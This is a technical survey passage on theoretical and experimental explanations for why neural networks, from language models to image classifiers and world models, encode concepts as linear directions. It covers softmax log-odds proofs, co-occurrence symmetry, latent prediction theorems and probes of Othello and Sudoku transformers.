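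Liu and colleagues tested the result on artificial data in which the network had to fill in one hidden item from all the others. Linear classifiers recovered the concepts more accurately as the number of observed items grew and left less uncertainty about the concepts. Liu and colleagues also used 27 sets of word pairs, one set per concept, to compare concept directions with the weights of linear probes in LLaMA-2 and Pythia models. Each probe aligned with its own concept's direction and hardly with the other 26. This agrees with the theorem but is not a strong test of it, because a probe trained to separate the pairs will tend to line up with their difference, and Lee and colleagues cite work showing that even random concepts are nearly perpendicular in spaces with so many dimensions.

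In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) studied next-token predictors that give the same probabilities. They proved that, under suitable conditions, if one of these predictors has a linear property, such as "easy" to "easiest" running parallel to "lucky" to "luckiest", they all do. For the concepts the result covers, linearity therefore follows from the probabilities and the form of the readout, so a model trained with a different optimiser would also have it if it reached the same probabilities.

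All of these results concern the last hidden state. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) tries to extend the analysis to earlier layers, using artificial languages whose sentences grow from a tree of hidden choices. Belief propagation gives the best possible next-token prediction for such a language by passing probabilities up from the observed tokens to the hidden choices and back down towards the token to be predicted. The paper constructs networks whose successive layers encode these probabilities linearly. With two languages, the layers use separate blocks of dimensions for the choices specific to each language and shared blocks for the more abstract choices. Trained transformers had representations consistent with the construction. But the linear encoding was a design choice, so the construction shows that linear middle layers are compatible with optimal prediction,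 not that prediction requires them.

### Symmetries in word co-occurrence

A concept with twelve values, such as the month, can take up several dimensions in Liu and colleagues' formula, which does not determine how the months are arranged there. Yet language models put the months on a circle. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derived this arrangement from the text itself. They worked with word embedding models such as word2vec, which learn one vector per word from how often words appear near each other. For words $i$ and $j$ with frequencies $P_i$ and $P_j$ that occur together with frequency $P_{ij}$, the relevant quantity is approximately

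$$M_{ij}\approx\log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j}$$

$M_{ij}$ is positive when words $i$ and $j$ appear together more often than chance would predict. Training finds vectors whose inner products reproduce $M$ as well as the available dimensions allow. The key assumption is that $M$ has a symmetry. For months, $M_{ij}$ depends only on how far apart $i$ and $j$ are in the year, so March and April appear together as often as August and September.

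Four seasons are enough to see the mechanism. Suppose the table is as follows.

| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Spring** | 1.0 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| **Summer** | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| **Autumn** | −0.4 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| **Winter** | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

Four-dimensional vectors can reproduce it exactly. In the first two coordinates, spring lies at $(0.84,\ 0)$, summer at $(0,\ 0.84)$, autumn at $(-0.84,\ 0)$ and winter at $(0,\ -0.84)$, so the seasons lie on a circle in calendar order. The third coordinate alternates between 0.22 and −0.22, and the fourth is 0.5 for all four seasons. A model limited to two dimensions of variation between the seasons would keep the circle and drop the small alternation.

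The same happens for any cycle. If the entries of a table depend only on distance around a loop, the table's natural coordinates (its eigenvectors) are sine and cosine waves. When co-occurrence fades smoothly with distance, the slowest waves have the most weight, and plotting the slowest sine against the slowest cosine gives a circle. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted circle in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the hidden states of a large language model.

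Years do not wrap around, so the waves trace an open, rippled curve. A linear probe can still decode the year from this curve, because a weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line. In the idealised case of many evenly spaced words along one dimension, the best linear probe on ten wave coordinates leaves at most about 14% of the variance unexplained. A good probe score for dates therefore does not mean the dates lie along a line.

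In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) modelled each word as a set of binary attributes that determine which words it occurs with. This alone reproduces the relation "king" − "man" + "woman" ≈ "queen". Co-occurrence statistics therefore yield directions when the underlying factor is binary and circles when it is cyclical.

Karkada and colleagues deleted all month–month co-occurrences from the statistics of Wikipedia, for a vocabulary of 25,000 words, and the 1,000-dimensional vectors for the months still formed a circle in the right order. This happens because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the reverse. The deletion affects only 144 entries of a huge table, so it barely changes the table's largest patterns, which depend on thousands of words. Number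 words such as "one" and "seventeen", which are not seasonal, could not restore the circle.

The proof covers only word embeddings. For language models, the evidence is that the shapes match. But language models also use context, which fixed word vectors can't do. When a prompt makes clear that "May" is the month and not the verb, the arrangement of the months becomes more circular from layer to layer, and the theory doesn't explain this change.

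### Linear relations and frequent pairs

If the statistics of text shape the geometry, rare words should have a less reliable one. One theorem contains this effect explicitly. Wang proved that an accurate softmax predictor places tokens close together when they occur in similar contexts. The correspondence between distance and dissimilarity has an error term of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon}{p}}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the model's average prediction error and $p$ is the frequency of the rarer token. At the same prediction error, a token that is a hundred times rarer has an error term ten times as large. In a simulation with 16 groups of tokens, distances and dissimilarities had a rank correlation of 0.79.

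Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, looked for a frequency effect in real models. They studied factual relations such as the one between a country and its capital. For each relation, they approximated the model's computation by a linear map

$$o\approx Ws+b$$

from the hidden state $s$ of the subject ("France") in a middle layer to the last hidden state $o$, from which the model produces the object ("Paris"). They computed $W$ from the model's own derivatives, averaged over eight examples. To test a map, they used it to edit the subject's hidden state so that the model would give a different answer, for instance that Miles Davis played the guitar instead of the trumpet. The share of successful edits is the map's causality score.

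Merullo and colleagues counted how often subjects and objects occurred together in the training text of OLMo-1B, OLMo-7B and GPT-J. In the OLMo models, a relation's average count correlated with its causality score at 0.82, compared with 0.66 for subject frequency and 0.59 for object frequency. Average causality scores exceeded 0.9 once the pairs had occurred together about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B, regardless of when in training that happened. Relations with frequent pairs already had good linear maps in the earliest checkpoint, after 41 billion tokens.

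A linear map formed consistently for relations above the frequency thresholds, but some relations below them had one too. A model can also know facts without representing them linearly when their terms rarely occur together. Stars and their constellations, for example, occurred together about 21 times on average. OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, but the linear map for this relation scored only 44%, so the model evidently retrieves these facts in some way that a single linear map does not capture.

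The pattern is regular enough that the quality of linear maps can be used to estimate how often an object appeared in the training text. A statistical model fitted to OLMo's linear maps estimated these frequencies for GPT-J to within a factor of ten in 65% of cases, compared with 31% for guessing the average frequency and 42% for using GPT-J's output probabilities and accuracy.

These results are correlations across relations, and common relations may differ from rare ones in other ways, such as how uniformly people phrase them. Nobody in this work made a relation rarer in one model's training text and compared that model with another. A linear map from subjects to objects also differs from a concept direction, since it may rearrange the whole space. Still, Jiang and colleagues give no reason why the same loss and optimiser would produce a good linear map for country–capital pairs and a poor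 one for star–constellation pairs in the same network. The difference must come from the data or from how far training on each relation has progressed.

### What the arguments use

The table sorts the main arguments by what each one needs.

| Argument | Readout | Training | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal odds (Jiang and colleagues) | softmax over inner products | learns the right odds | same odds wherever the concept is open |
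| Gradient descent (Jiang and colleagues) | inner products, exponential loss | gradient descent, run without end | contexts that settle the concept |
| Log posteriors (Liu and colleagues) | softmax over inner products | learns the right probabilities | shared concepts generate context and target |
| Similar contexts (Wang) | softmax over inner products | small prediction error | tokens that are not too rare |
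| Symmetry (Karkada and colleagues) | inner products, no softmax | best fit in few dimensions | co-occurrence depends only on distance |

None of these proofs requires the target to be the next token. In the softmax arguments, a training example is a pair consisting of a context $x$ and a target $y$, and the formulas don't depend on where $y$ appears in the text. Each proof would still hold, line by line, if the model predicted the preceding token, with the following words as context instead of the preceding ones. Wang's theorem covers both kinds of context, and the simulations by Jiang and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues involve no order. Co-occurrence counts also discard order within the window, so "ski" near "December" counts the same whichever word comes first.

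The choice of target does change the set of pairs. In "The ruler of the kingdom is a ___ who loves his people", a next-token predictor sees only the words before the gap, which don't specify the ruler's gender. A masked predictor also sees "his", which nearly determines it. The next-token predictor therefore has to match the odds between tokens, while the masked predictor has to separate them by a margin. As a result, the two objectives can give a concept a different amount of variance, or a different degree of alignment, on the same text. This difference comes from which contexts the data contain, and the proofs treat it that way.

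The softmax isn't necessary either, at least for word vectors. Word2vec's most common variant scores each pair of words separately with a yes-or-no loss, and it still produces directions for binary attributes and circles for months. The arguments share only inner products that link two sets of vectors, a loss that rewards reproducing the statistics of pairs, and regularities in those statistics. A network that classifies images has all of these, with images as contexts and labels as targets, and Thrampoulidis treats next-token prediction itself as classification in which one input can have several correct labels.

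The "next" in next-token prediction could still matter in the middle of the network. A language model that reads from left to right reuses the middle-layer hidden states of earlier tokens for every later prediction, so those states have to help predict many targets. The proofs for the last layer don't account for this reuse, because they give each context one vector and one target.

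## Proofs for classification and latent prediction

### Classification and the log-odds of classes

An image classifier ends in the same softmax over inner products as a language model, with one vector $u_c$ per class instead of one per token. Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process*, proved that training such a classifier can recover the underlying factors of the images up to a linear map. In their model of the data, the factors of an image, such as size and position, form a point $z$ on a sphere. Each class has a centre $v_c$ on that sphere, and its images come from points scattered around the centre:

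$$p(z\mid c)\propto\exp(\kappa\,v_c\cdot z)$$

A larger $\kappa$ means a tighter cluster. An unknown function $g$ then turns $z$ into an image. The function can be highly nonlinear, as long as no two points produce the same image.

If all classes are equally common, Bayes' rule makes the true log-odds of class $c$ against class $c'$ equal to $\kappa(v_c-v_{c'})\cdot z$, which is linear in the factors. The classifier's own log-odds are linear in its hidden state, written $h(z)$ for the image made from $z$. At the lowest possible loss the classifier gives the true probabilities, so

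$$h(z)\cdot(u_c-u_{c'})=\kappa\,(v_c-v_{c'})\cdot z$$

Suppose $\kappa=1$ and there are two factors and three classes, with centres $(1,0)$ for cats, $(-1,0)$ for dogs and $(0,-1)$ for fish. The log-odds of cat against dog are $2z_1$, and those of cat against fish are $z_1+z_2$. If the classifier's cat vector minus its dog vector is $(1,1)$, and its cat vector minus its fish vector is $(1,-1)$, then $h_1+h_2=2z_1$ and $h_1-h_2=z_1+z_2$. The only solution is $h=\left(\tfrac{3z_1+z_2}{2},\ \tfrac{z_1-z_2}{2}\right)$. Both entries are linear in the factors, however complicated $g$ is.

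The labels don't have to be human categories. Reizinger and colleagues proved a similar result for a method that gives every training image its own label and trains the network to tell the images apart. The proof requires enough classes, with centres spread widely over the sphere.

In simulations with five factors and 100 classes, a linear map recovered the factors from the classifier's hidden states with an R² of 0.998. The R² fell to 0.82 with twenty factors, and to 0.66 with five factors when the images clustered very tightly around their class centres. On Shapes 3D, a benchmark of rendered objects, a convolutional network was trained only to classify objects by category. Linear predictions of object size from its hidden states correlated with the true values at 0.99, compared with 0.21 for predictions from the raw pixels. The comparison did not include an untrained network of the same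 width, which might also have predicted size well.

The proof relies heavily on the assumption that the true log-odds are linear in the factors. If they depended on the square of a factor, the same algebra would make the hidden state linear in the square. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, take linear log-odds as their starting point and work out how many dimensions the hidden state needs. Let $n'$ be the number of independent directions in the space of factors that affect the labels. If the hidden state has at least $n'$ dimensions, every optimal classifier satisfies

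$$h(z)=Az+\nu(z)$$

where $A$ is a fixed matrix and $\nu(z)$ is a part of the hidden state that has no effect on the scores. That part can be nonlinear or arbitrary. A factor that makes no difference to any label therefore has no guarantee at all.

With fewer than $n'$ dimensions, the best encoder is generally nonlinear. Zhou and Klindt tested this with labels that depended on eight directions and hidden states of two to ten dimensions. Below eight dimensions, a nonlinear encoder came closer to the true probabilities than a linear one, and with eight or more, both were almost exact. Language models use a few thousand dimensions to predict a vocabulary that is often many times larger. If the true log-odds between tokens vary in more independent directions than the hidden state has dimensions, the best language model would encode the factors nonlinearly even under these favourable assumptions.

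Zhou and Klindt also cover sparse factors, of which only a few are active at a time. The labels may then depend on only $n'$ mixtures of the $n$ factors, where $n' < n$. The hidden state is linear in all $n$ factors, but an ordinary linear probe recovers only about $n'/n$ of their variance. A method that searches for the sparsest explanation of the hidden state can recover every factor, provided that different sparse combinations of factors give distinguishable mixtures.

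### Why nonlinear features lose correlation

Latent prediction has no class vectors and no softmax, so there are no log-odds to compare. The theorem of Klindt and colleagues uses the correlation between two views instead. Their world has $N$ factors, each an independent Gaussian variable with mean 0 and variance 1. The second view of a scene has the factors

$$z'=\rho z+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\eta$$

where $\eta$ is fresh Gaussian noise and $\rho$, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between the views. At $\rho=0.9$, each factor in the second view is 0.9 times its old value plus about 0.44 times the noise, which keeps its variance at 1. An unknown function $g$ turns both sets of factors into observations, and the encoder turns these into hidden states $h(z)$ and $h(z')$ with $N$ entries. Training minimises the average squared distance between the two hidden states, subject to the constraint that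 $h(z)$ follows a standard Gaussian distribution.

Under this constraint every entry of the hidden state has variance 1, so expanding the square gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h(z')-h(z)\rVert^2=2\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(1-\mathbb{E}[h_i(z')\,h_i(z)]\big)$$

Minimising the distance therefore means maximising the correlation of each entry with itself across the two views.

Consider a single factor. The linear feature $h(z)=z$ has correlation $\rho$. For a quadratic feature, take $(z^2-1)/\sqrt2$, which also has mean 0 and variance 1. Given the first view, the expected value of $z'^2-1$ is

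$$\rho^2z^2+(1-\rho^2)-1=\rho^2(z^2-1)$$

so the quadratic feature has correlation $\rho^2$, which is smaller than $\rho$. The same pattern holds for higher powers. The Hermite polynomials $z$, $z^2-1$, $z^3-3z$ and so on are uncorrelated with one another under a Gaussian distribution, and the one of degree $d$ has correlation $\rho^d$ across views. Any feature with mean 0 and finite variance is a weighted sum of them. If $w_d$ is the share of a feature's variance at degree $d$, its correlation is

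$$w_1\rho+w_2\rho^2+w_3\rho^3+\dots\le\rho$$

with equality only when $w_1=1$, that is, when the feature is linear. At $\rho=0.9$ the numbers are as follows.

| Feature | Linear share of variance | Quadratic share | Correlation across views | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Even mix | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.855 | 0.29 |
| Quadratic | 0 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.38 |

With several factors, a product such as $z_1z_2$ counts as degree 2 and also has correlation $\rho^2$. Every entry of the best hidden state is therefore a weighted sum of the factors. Because the entries must be uncorrelated and have variance 1, the weights form a matrix $Q$ that is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. The lowest possible loss is $2(1-\rho)N$, and only functions of the form $h(z)=Qz$ reach it. Klindt and colleagues checked the steps of the proof in Lean, assuming standard results such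 as the properties of Hermite polynomials.

The result requires both parts of the training problem, the Gaussian constraint and the alignment of the two views. Without alignment, one could rotate every point of a two-dimensional Gaussian cloud by an angle that grows with its distance from the centre, which scrambles the factors in a spiral but leaves the cloud's distribution unchanged. The Gaussian constraint can be weakened, however. The proof uses only the facts that the hidden state's entries are uncorrelated and have mean 0 and variance 1, so it also covers methods that decorrelate the hidden state without making it Gaussian. In simulations with up to 2,048 factors, Klindt and colleagues recovered the factors with an R² above 0.999 under either the Gaussian or the weaker constraint.

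Real training never reaches the exact optimum, and a further theorem bounds the damage. If the loss exceeds that of a linear encoder with the same variance by $\delta$, the nonlinear part of the hidden state has variance at most

$$D=\frac{\delta}{2\rho(1-\rho)}$$

For the even mix in the table, $\delta$ is 0.09 and $D$ is 0.5, which is exactly its quadratic share. An excess loss of 0.01 would allow a nonlinear variance of at most 0.056. At $\rho=0.99$, however, the same excess would allow up to 0.51, because even a strongly nonlinear feature barely raises the loss when the two views are nearly identical.

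A linear probe can undo a rotation, so every factor has a direction in the hidden state, but a single entry usually mixes several factors. Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026), in *DSReg*, point out that no constraint on the distribution could prevent this, because rotating a standard Gaussian leaves it unchanged. In their example, a robot has to slide a cup without moving a nearby knife. If one entry mixes the two positions, changing that entry changes both. They proved that a further rotation separates the factors if it minimizes the number of entries each part of the observation depends on, summed over all parts. This requires that no two factors affect exactly the same parts of the observation and that their effects do not cancel.

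The theorem compares the two hidden states directly, whereas world models usually put a learned predictor between them. A flexible predictor could compensate for a nonlinear distortion in the encoder, which would remove the penalty on that distortion. This did not happen in a simulation with eight factors, where the R² was 0.989 without a predictor, 0.987 with a linear one and 0.988 with a nonlinear one.

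### When the factors are not Gaussian

Klindt and colleagues also proved a converse. It applies to worlds where the factors are independent, both views have the same distribution, and each factor in the second view is a function of its value in the first view plus independent noise. In such a world, if every optimal encoder with uncorrelated, unit-variance entries is linear, the factors must be Gaussian.

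Training selects the function of a factor whose values correlate most strongly across views. The proof treats the change between views as a continuous random process with constant noise. In that setting, the best function is a straight line only if the slope of the factor's log density is also linear. The log density is then a downward parabola, so the factor is Gaussian. For any other distribution the theory covers, the best function is a curve that always rises with the factor.

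If a hidden state encodes temperature along a rising curve, a linear regression will get some temperatures wrong, but a linear classifier for "hot" can still be perfect because a threshold on the curve is also a threshold on the temperature. Many concepts that people want to monitor are closer to yes-or-no judgements than to measurements, so losing exact linearity may matter less than the converse suggests. With several factors, the curves could combine in more complicated ways. Klindt and colleagues expect factors with identical distributions and dynamics to share one curve and otherwise mix only by rotation, but they leave a rigorous proof to future work.

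The converse depends on the constraint placed on the hidden states as well as on the distribution of the factors. In a second proof, Klindt and colleagues require the hidden states to have the same distribution as the factors, whatever that is, and let the two views differ by a vanishingly small amount of noise. Any smooth, invertible encoder that is optimal then preserves all distances, so it is linear apart from a possible shift. The factors need not be Gaussian, but the designer would have to know their distribution before training the network.

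In simulations that varied the factors' distribution from heavy-tailed to flat, linear recovery was best for Gaussian factors under every constraint tested. Heavy tails reduced recovery less under the full Gaussian constraint than under decorrelation. Purposeful behaviour can produce factors that are far from Gaussian, such as the joint angles in the recordings that Klindt and colleagues used of a simulated robot arm under a trained controller.

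### When some factors persist longer than others

The theorem gives every factor the same correlation $\rho$, but real factors differ in how long they persist. In a video, the colour of a car stays the same from frame to frame while its indicator blinks. Suppose there are three Gaussian factors with correlations 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 across views, and the hidden state has room for three features. The correlation of a product of factors is the product of their correlations.

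| Feature | Correlation across views | Contribution to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| $z_1$ | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| $z_2$ | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| $z_1z_2$ | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| $(z_1^2-1)/\sqrt2$ | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| $(z_2^2-1)/\sqrt2$ | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| $z_3$ | 0.30 | 1.40 |

Encoding the three factors gives a loss of 1.80. Replacing $z_3$ with $z_1z_2$ lowers it to 0.78. The optimal hidden state therefore contains the first two factors and a nonlinear combination of them, but not the third factor.

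Enlarging the hidden state would add $z_3$ only after 77 other features, namely $z_1$, $z_2$ and their nonlinear combinations up to degree 11. A combination of degree $d$ has a correlation of $0.9^d$, which stays above 0.3 up to degree 11.

This example is an inference from the spectral result, and it is exact when the constraint requires only uncorrelated entries with unit variance. The feature $z_1z_2$ is not Gaussian, so the full Gaussian constraint might lead to a different optimum. Klindt and colleagues saw the predicted failure in a test with unequal correlations, where the encoder learned the quadratic feature of a persistent factor instead of a short-lived factor. For all factors to take precedence over nonlinear features, the smallest correlation must exceed the square of the largest. If the largest correlation is 0.9, for example, all the others must be above 0.81.

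Having fewer entries than factors is less harmful when all factors persist equally. In simulations with eight factors and fewer than eight entries, the encoder recovered as many factors as it had entries and left out the rest. Cross-entropy training under a similar shortage favours a nonlinear compromise, because a classifier has to approximate all the log-odds at once, whereas latent prediction can leave out the factors that do not fit.

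### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Latent prediction can also lead separate networks to learn similar representations. As Balestriero and LeCun recount, Huh and colleagues observed that the representations of vision and language models become more similar as the models grow. They conjectured that both kinds of model converge on a single statistical model of reality, and called this the Platonic representation hypothesis.

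In October 2026 Balestriero and LeCun proved a version of it for latent prediction. They assume that the world has a finite number of states and that each modality, such as images or text, shows every state in its own way, so that any two states can be told apart within that modality. One encoder is trained only on images and another only on text. If the positive pairs link the same states with the same probabilities in both modalities, and the best solution is unique up to rotation, the two encoders compute the same representation up to a rotation.

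The loss depends only on hidden states, so it can be written in terms of the states of the world, without reference to the pixels or words. Both encoders are therefore solving the same problem. If the constraint makes the $k$ entries of the hidden state uncorrelated with unit variance, the solution consists of the leading eigenvectors of a table that records how often training pairs any two states. This solution is unique up to rotation if the $k$-th eigenvalue is larger than the next one.

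Two networks can agree without being linear in the factors. If both encoders learned from the three-factor world above, with the same views and the same choice among the tied features, they could agree perfectly and both lack the third factor. The theorem does imply that if a concept has a direction in the text encoder, the rotation turns it into a direction in the image encoder. A probe fitted to one network would work on the other once someone has found the rotation from a few matched examples.

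The positive pairs of two modalities never match exactly. Let $K_1$ and $K_2$ be their tables of paired states, rescaled for how common each state is, and let $\delta$ be the gap after the $k$-th eigenvalue of $K_2$. After the best rotation, the root-mean-square distance between the two representations is at most

$$\frac{2\sqrt2}{\delta}\,\lVert K_1-K_2\rVert_F$$

where the last factor is the square root of the sum of squared differences between the tables. In 300 randomly generated worlds, the actual distance was never more than 18% of the best bound in the theorem, so the bound is safe but loose.

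Balestriero and LeCun then distinguish positive pairs by what the two views share. Two captions that different people wrote for one photograph share the scene but not the wording, while two fragments of a single caption share both. If the fragments preserve wording better than they preserve some features of the scene, training on them can use part of the hidden state for wording. An image encoder has no counterpart for those dimensions, so no rotation can align them. Likewise, training on two crops of one photograph can use part of the hidden state for the viewpoint and lighting they share.

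### Next-token prediction as latent prediction

Balestriero and LeCun split the next-token loss into an agreement term and a term that prevents collapse. The positive pair is a document prefix and the token that follows it. A network encodes the prefix, and the table of unembedding vectors encodes the token. Like two fragments of one caption, the prefix and token come from the same document, so they also share an author, a style and a choice of words.

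Neural collapse also pairs contexts, though less directly, by drawing together those that lead to the same next token. This can link two descriptions of the same scene, but it also links unrelated contexts that are followed by a common word such as "the". Balestriero and LeCun suggest that language models therefore need very large amounts of text before their representations line up with those of vision models. In their experiments, text encoders trained on several captions of the same image needed far less data to align.

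Next-token prediction has the same form as latent prediction but not the same guarantees. The theorems on latent prediction assume a single encoder and constrain the distribution of its outputs, whereas next-token prediction has two different encoders and a collapse term that depends on the whole table of token vectors. Its loss also determines the hidden states at best up to an invertible linear map, which leaves more freedom than a rotation. Balestriero and LeCun therefore treat the claim that next-token prediction uses dimensions for style as a prediction to test, because their theorem about wording does not strictly apply.

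The comparison still narrows what could be special about next-token prediction. On this view, it is one of many ways to choose which two things a network learns to match, and that choice determines which features of the world the network retains. Style and wording are useless only when the goal is agreement with images. Someone who wants to read an author's tone or intent from a hidden state would need the very features that training on two independent captions leaves out.

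### Linearity as a condition for new combinations

Another argument for linear concepts starts from the ability to generalise compositionally rather than from a training objective. A network has this ability if it recognises familiar concepts in combinations it has not seen, such as a person sitting on a cat. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) asked what structure a network's representations must have for it to do this.

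They consider $k$ yes-or-no concepts, which have $2^k$ combinations, and train linear readouts on the hidden states of only some of these combinations, using gradient descent on a cross-entropy loss. They require the readouts to be able to represent every combination, to classify the unseen combinations correctly, and to give the same probabilities whichever permitted set of combinations they learned from. A permitted set can be any $2^{k-1}+1$ combinations, just over half of the total, or it can be one starting combination and the $k$ others that differ from it in a single concept.

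If all three requirements hold, each hidden state is a sum with one vector for each concept:

$$h(c_1,\dots,c_k)=a_{1,c_1}+a_{2,c_2}+\dots+a_{k,c_k}$$

The difference between the two vectors of one concept is a concept direction, and the directions of different concepts are perpendicular.

A small example shows why a sum alone is not enough. Let the hidden states be $(0,0)$ for a cat indoors, $(1,0)$ for a dog indoors, $(1,1)$ for a cat outdoors and $(2,1)$ for a dog outdoors. Going from cat to dog always adds $(1,0)$ and going outdoors always adds $(1,1)$, so each concept has a direction. Suppose a cat–dog readout is trained on every combination except the cat outdoors. Gradient descent tends towards the boundary with the widest margin, which is where the first coordinate equals 0.5. The cat outdoors has a first coordinate of 1, so the readout classifies it as a dog. If going outdoors added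 $(0,1)$ instead, the two directions would be perpendicular, the cat outdoors would be at $(0,1)$, and the same boundary would classify it correctly.

In this argument, the cross-entropy loss trains the readouts, and the encoder can have been trained in any way, including by latent prediction. Uselis and colleagues therefore studied DINO, CLIP and SigLIP, encoders with different training objectives, though CLIP and SigLIP both learn from images and captions. They found that the hidden states were partly sums of this kind, with nearly perpendicular directions, and that networks with more of this structure handled unseen combinations better.

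The theorem implies that a network with this ability must have linear concepts, but not that training will produce the ability. It also requires identical probabilities from every permitted training set, a condition that no real network meets and that Uselis and colleagues call an idealisation. A network that generalises through a nonlinear readout could keep its concepts in a nonlinear form until the last linear layer. Still, the argument gives a reason, independent of text or tokens, to expect linear concepts. It applies best to concepts that a network has to recognise across many unfamiliar settings.

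### Actions and rewards

World models often predict the next state from both the current state and an action. Liu, Huang and Shi (2026) proved in *I Act Therefore I Am* that including the action can separate the factors without the Gaussian assumption. Their training problem combines accurate prediction with a term that spreads the hidden states as evenly as possible. If different actions change the behaviour of the factors in sufficiently varied ways, each entry of the optimal hidden state depends on exactly one factor. For $d$ factors, this condition involves $2d+1$ suitable actions.

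The guarantee is stronger than that of Klindt and colleagues in that no factors are mixed, but weaker in that each entry may be any invertible function of its factor. For example, a network could encode speed as its logarithm. A linear classifier could still detect high speeds from that one entry, but a linear regression would predict the speeds inaccurately.

None of these theorems covers training on reward. The obstacle is that reward doesn't always penalise a network for discarding information. A network that chooses between actions with a softmax and receives only a final score needs only to choose the best action in every state to get the highest score. It can do this even if it maps all states with the same best action to a single point, which discards everything else about them. Cross-entropy and latent prediction both penalise this loss of information, at least for the factors that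 affect their targets.

The algebra of the cross-entropy proof does carry over to one common variant, in which training adds a bonus of weight $\tau$ for keeping the choice of action random. By a standard result, the best policy then gives each action a probability proportional to $\exp(Q_a/\tau)$, where $Q_a$ is the value of the action, that is, the total reward and bonus to expect after taking it. Equating the log-odds as before gives

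$$h\cdot(u_a-u_b)=\frac{Q_a-Q_b}{\tau}$$

The hidden state therefore encodes differences in value linearly, but it encodes a factor of the world linearly only to the extent that those differences are linear in the factor. The number of equations also matters. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens provides more independent differences than a hidden state has dimensions, but a game with four moves provides only three, so the equations constrain at most three directions of the hidden state.

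## Experiments on what the next-token loss makes a network encode

The proofs for next-token prediction assume idealised data and describe either the best possible solution or what training would approach if it never stopped. To see what real networks encode, researchers have trained small ones, first on board games and later in other artificial worlds where every underlying factor is known.

### Othello and Sudoku

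In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of Othello in which both players chose legal moves at random. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc, and training minimised the cross-entropy of the next move. The network never received the board or the rules, yet its top prediction was illegal in only 0.01% of cases. When the researchers removed all games with one of the four possible opening moves from the training data, the error rate was still only 0.02%, so memorised games cannot explain the result.

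The legal moves depend on where the discs lie, so Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Error rates fell as low as 1.7% with nonlinear probes but never below 20% with linear probes, compared with 27–29% for an untrained network. The encoding of the board therefore appeared to be nonlinear.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) then relabeled each disc as "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. This raised the accuracy of linear probes in the best layer from 75% to 99.6%.

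To explain the difference, let $m$ be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let $t$ be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. A disc is black when $m\,t=1$ and white when $m\,t=-1$. Colour therefore depends on the product $m\,t$, which no linear function of $m$ and $t$ can compute, for the same reason that none can compute whether exactly one of two statements is true. A probe for colour can still find the empty squares, about 53% of the board, and guess the colour of the others. Its accuracy would then be about $53+47/2\approx 76\%$, close to what Nanda and colleagues measured. The rules of Othello are the same for both players, so a network can predict legal moves from $m$ without computing colour.

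The baselines from untrained networks are less clear. Nanda and colleagues report 34–37% accuracy for a linear probe on an untrained network, which is worse than answering "empty" every time. In the earlier work, a probe on an untrained network reached 71–73%. Training has a large effect even against the higher baseline, and steering showed that the trained network uses the directions. Nanda and colleagues changed the owner of a disc by adding a direction at every layer. The predicted moves then contained 0.10 errors on average relative to the legal moves on the altered board, compared with 2.72 without the intervention.

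The result holds for other games on the same board. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained transformers on variants with different rules, including one in which a player removes surrounded discs instead of flipping them. Linear probes could read "mine", "yours" and "empty" in every variant. They also trained one network on both ordinary games and games with scrambled move tokens. Its directions for the two kinds of game were nearly orthogonal, with an average cosine of 0.03. A rotation raised this to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions. The geometry therefore came from the structure of the game and did not depend on which token stood for which square.

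The directions are also related to one another. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, built all 192 of them (64 squares, three states each) from one vector per square and one vector per state. This probe also reached 99%, with 56,582 parameters, while an ordinary linear probe has 98,304. A list of separate directions can therefore describe such a code accurately without showing how it is organised.

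Training data make a difference even within Othello. According to earlier work described in *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026), a model trained on championship games may accept a move after one opening and reject it after another that leads to the same board. Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes also had a higher error rate on their championship model (at least 9.4%) than on the one trained on random games. This could be because the championship model learned from far fewer games (about 110,000, compared with 20 million) or because expert players reach a narrower range of positions.

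In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained a transformer on the steps a program took to solve 2.7 million Sudoku puzzles. It completed 97.5% of new grids correctly. Linear probes for the most obvious label, the digit in a cell, levelled off at 80%. Probes for whether a digit already appeared in a given row, column or box reached 100% in the middle layers. The rules depend on these facts, because a digit may go into an empty cell only if its row, column and box all lack it. When the researchers edited the hidden state to mark the digit as already present in all three, the network's top prediction changed in 99% of cases.

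Part of the reason may be that the network has only 576 dimensions. The 243 facts about rows, columns and boxes can fit as independent directions, but the contents of 81 cells with nine possible digits would need 729 dimensions.

### A truth direction from statements that occur together

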